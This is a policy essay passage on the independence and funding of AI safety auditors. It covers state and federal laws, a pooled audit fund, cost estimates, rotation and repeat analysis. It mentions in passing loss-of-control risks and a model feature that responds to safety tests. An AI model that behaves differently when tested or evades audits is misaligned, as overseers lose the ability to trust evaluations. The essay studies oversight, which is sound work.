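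The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". Anthropic could not use Goodfire for an audit under the Act while owning Goodfire shares. The rule also covers the more familiar case of an auditor that owns shares in the lab.

The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers anything beyond ownership, such as Accenture's joint products with Anthropic. The audit provision also sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, or on how many years the auditor can stay. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Illinois would therefore bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic because of Anthropic's tiny stake in it, but would allow an auditor to earn nearly all its income from a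 renewable contract with the developer it audits.

The Illinois audit also checks compliance, not what happens inside a model. Much of it concerns whether the developer has followed a safety framework that it wrote itself. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", but a developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need model weights to check whether it followed its own procedures. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. It redacts the published report itself, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

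CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces one of two laws that California passed in September 2026. The law covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone conducting these audits must register with the state. A registered auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A large equity stake would presumably fail this test, but whether a stake of less than half a percent would fail is open to dispute.

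AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois's rules about other ties. An auditor may not examine a system that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company, so Goodfire could not help repair an OpenAI training run and then audit the repair. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

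Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have prohibited auditors from having a financial interest in the company, with an exception. Earlier versions also would have barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids auditors from discussing a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could begin those talks as soon as their work on it ends.

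The other California law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which labs do not have to hire. The agency must consider whether an organization manages its conflicts of interest and has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. That phrase might cover an evaluator that relies on a lab's free tokens for its daily work, but the agency has not decided yet. Each year, designated organizations must report any changes in their funding that affect their independence.

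The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, went to House committees in July (LegiScan, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, it would require annual outside audits and create a federal licence for verification organizations, with conflict-of-interest rules. An earlier discussion draft left those rules to a federal centre. If the final law did the same, the centre would decide whether a lab could own part of its auditor. The bill would also have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, monitor whether there are enough auditors.

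Koivula and Tlaie wrote that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessment in specified situations, while WFAE reported that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. Both can be right, because the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the act. Neither account mentions a ban on labs owning evaluators. A reader who relies on an assessment under the code should ask the lab how it decided that its evaluator was independent.

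### Standards from evaluators and labs

The open letter of 18 September 2026 is looser than the Illinois provision on some ties and stricter on others. It asks that frontier labs neither own nor govern embedded evaluators, and a lab with a 0.4% stake in an evaluator hardly owns it. But the letter also rules out other significant commercial business with the lab, which the Illinois provision does not mention. METR would meet this condition, since free tokens are not commercial business with a lab.

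"Significant" is the word most likely to cause disputes. A $500,000 contract would be trivial for Accenture but could be a quarter of a small research group's income. Measuring significance against the evaluator's income would flag the research group but miss a consulting firm for which one lab's products are a small but promising line of business. A sensible test would cover both the money and whether the evaluator helps sell the lab's models.

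The letter's signers included evaluators, some of whom could win work if labs stopped hiring large consultancies. That is a reason to check whether the condition makes sense. It does, since accountants have worked under a similar one for decades.

Anthropic proposed its own definition in June 2026, in a set of recommendations for legislation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes it. Under this definition, an evaluator should not have "a financial interest in the developer", and individual reviewers should be free of major conflicts. Read literally, this rules out an evaluator that owns Anthropic shares but not one in which Anthropic owns shares. A law that copied the wording would not cover Anthropic's own tie to Goodfire.

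The rest of Anthropic's proposal is more demanding. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of a developer's risk report and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate. They would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Anthropic also asked for government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. These terms are better than those some evaluators have now.

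Miles Brundage of AVERI argued in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that demand for independent audits could also come from investment firms, which might insist on audits when putting very large sums into AI companies, to avoid taking on unknown risks. A prospective investor who hires an auditor would want to hear about flaws before buying. Existing shareholders are less reliable clients, because a bad report would lower the value of their shares.

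### A fund that chooses the auditor

Koivula and Tlaie offer the most developed plan for changing who pays. They model it on boiler inspection in Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organizations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices. The owners paid for the inspections collectively, so an inspector's income did not depend on pleasing each owner.

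Under the plan, the leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies in 2025, so the contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. They consider that similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

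Capital spending is an imperfect base, because some labs rent most of their computers from cloud companies. A lab that rents could spend as much on training as a rival that builds its own data centres, yet contribute far less. Total spending on computing would be a fairer base.

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, would help start the fund, but an independent nonprofit would run it. The Forum's existing AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, initially managed it. An independent manager would also reduce the antitrust problems that competitors can face when they pool money. The fund would define who qualifies as an assessor and which methods it accepts. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

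One of the suggested qualifications, a track record in testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, could bring back some dependence on labs. The easiest way to build such a record is to work with a lab, so new groups without lab connections would struggle to qualify. The fund could accept work on open-weight models instead.

The plan removes the lab's power to reward a particular assessor, but labs would still supply all of the fund's money. If contributions were voluntary, labs that disliked the fund's choices could threaten to leave together, which would put the manager under the same pressure that individual assessors face now. A levy set by law would largely solve this. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, which takes effect in January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), though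 that money will not pay the auditors.

### The cost of twelve audits a year

Suppose a levy on six labs pays for two white-box audits of each lab every year. The examining team has six people for four months, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, and costs $25,000 per person-month, as assumed earlier. The other figures are also assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Examining team | 24 person-months | $600,000 |
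| Computing and secure workspace | Flat allowance | $400,000 |
| Second team, to repeat the main results | 3 people for 2 months | $150,000 |
| Running the fund | 15% of the items above | $172,500 |
| Total | | $1,322,500 |

Twelve audits would cost about $15.9 million a year, or $2.6 million per lab if the labs split the cost equally. If each lab had $50 billion in capital spending, a levy at Koivula and Tlaie's rate would raise $150 million, enough for 113 audits. Even if each audit cost five times as much as in the table, the twelve would use only a little over half of that money.

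The fund would run out of qualified people much sooner than money. Each audit takes 30 person-months, including the second team's work, so twelve audits would need 30 people working full time for a year. Conducting 113 in a year would need about 280. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in 2026, and most were not interpretability researchers. A fund with $150 million would do better to spend much of it on training examiners and on methods that outsiders can test on open models.

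The fund would keep a list of qualified teams. For each audit, it would exclude those with a barred tie to the lab and draw one of the others at random. Goodfire would be excluded from the draw for Anthropic because of the shares and for OpenAI because of its work there, but it could examine the other four labs. The fund would also have to choose the question and the model, because if the lab chose them, an independent team could spend four months on a behaviour that nobody was worried about.

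A levy alone would not give auditors access. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. The law that created the levy would therefore need to give the assigned team a right to the weights, activations and training records, with large penalties for refusing. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a frontier lab might prefer to pay rather than face an embarrassing report.

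### Rotation and repeat analysis

Koivula and Tlaie would also limit how long an assessor can work with one company. An assessor on its last contract with that company has no renewal to protect, though it may still hope for work at other labs or for a job.

The argument against rotation is that it wastes experience. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* defends "sustained relationships" with outside testers as a way to keep up with emerging risks. OpenAI has an interest in keeping testers it knows, but the point is fair for interpretability, where a team has to learn how a lab stores its activations and which checkpoints are worth examining.

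Changing audit teams takes time because each new team must learn the lab's systems. If this takes one month of a four-month audit, changing teams for every audit would use a quarter of the audit time. With two audits a year, changing teams every three years would use one month of audit time in 24, or about 4%. Three years is short by the standards of financial auditing but long enough for embedded staff to become friends with lab employees, so the fund might also replace some team members each year.

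Having a second team repeat the analysis makes it riskier for an evaluator to hide a flaw. Under the incentive condition, an evaluator that faces a 30% chance of exposure has a financial reason to report a flaw only if the lab supplies less than 30% of its income. If a second team raised the chance of exposure to 50%, the income limit would also rise to 50%. An evaluator with one client would still gain by staying silent, so repeat analysis works best alongside a cap on fees or a pooled fund.

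According to the Frontier Model Forum, labs and assessors usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. The team repeating a test needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to obtain. Repeat tests can reveal results that depend on small changes of wording, or mistakes in the original code. Models also vary from run to run, so a small difference between two teams' results doesn't necessarily mean that either team made a mistake.

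For an interpretability audit, the second team should also start from the raw activations and label the features before it sees the first team's labels. Otherwise it might accept the label "formal language" for a feature that also responds to safety tests. If the teams disagree, the report can include both interpretations. This is less satisfying than a single verdict, but it gives readers an idea of how much the findings depend on one group's judgment.

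A second team increases the security risk because more outsiders handle the lab's most valuable files. Both teams could work on the lab's own machines, one after the other, so that no second copy of the weights exists.

### Donors, governments and excluded experts

One objection to philanthropic funding is that rich donors to AI safety often own shares in the labs, as the dispute over METR's donors showed. A funder can reduce this problem without selling its shares by paying several years of grants in advance. If a foundation has already paid an evaluator $30 million to cover three years, it cannot take the money back after a harsh report in the first year. The evaluator would still want the next grant, so it also helps to have several donors whose wealth comes from different sources.

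Government funding avoids this problem, but governments have few people who can interpret a model's activations. In Illinois, for example, audit reports will go to the state's emergency management agency, which is unlikely to employ many specialists in sparse autoencoders. A government can instead pay and assign outside teams, as the fund in the example does, and keep a few experts to check their work. Its greatest advantage is that it can require labs to give auditors access.

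Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI systems, compete with other countries and sometimes quarrel with evaluators over politics. An official who wanted a domestic lab to succeed might prefer to keep a critical report quiet. A law guaranteeing the evaluator several years of funding and the right to publish would reduce that official's influence over the result.

The most serious objection to strict rules is that they might exclude the people best able to do the work. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's independence and competence requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Business groups that opposed AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the present supply of AI auditing "virtually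 non-existent".

Part of the answer is to allow time. Illinois gave developers and auditors about 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits, during which organizations can hire and train people. Time will also help some former lab employees, who usually cannot sell their shares straight away, as Koivula and Tlaie note. A rule requiring immediate sale would exclude them even if they were willing to sell.

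The number of eligible examiners also depends on whether a rule bars ties to the lab under examination or to any lab. Suppose there are 60 qualified researchers and six labs, and a different ten researchers have a disqualifying tie to each lab. Barring researchers only from examining the lab they have a tie to leaves 50 possible examiners for every lab, while barring anyone with a tie to any lab leaves none. The narrower rule would allow someone who owns shares in one lab to examine its rival, and that person would have a reason to be too harsh. The fund could allow for this by choosing a second team with no tie to either lab.
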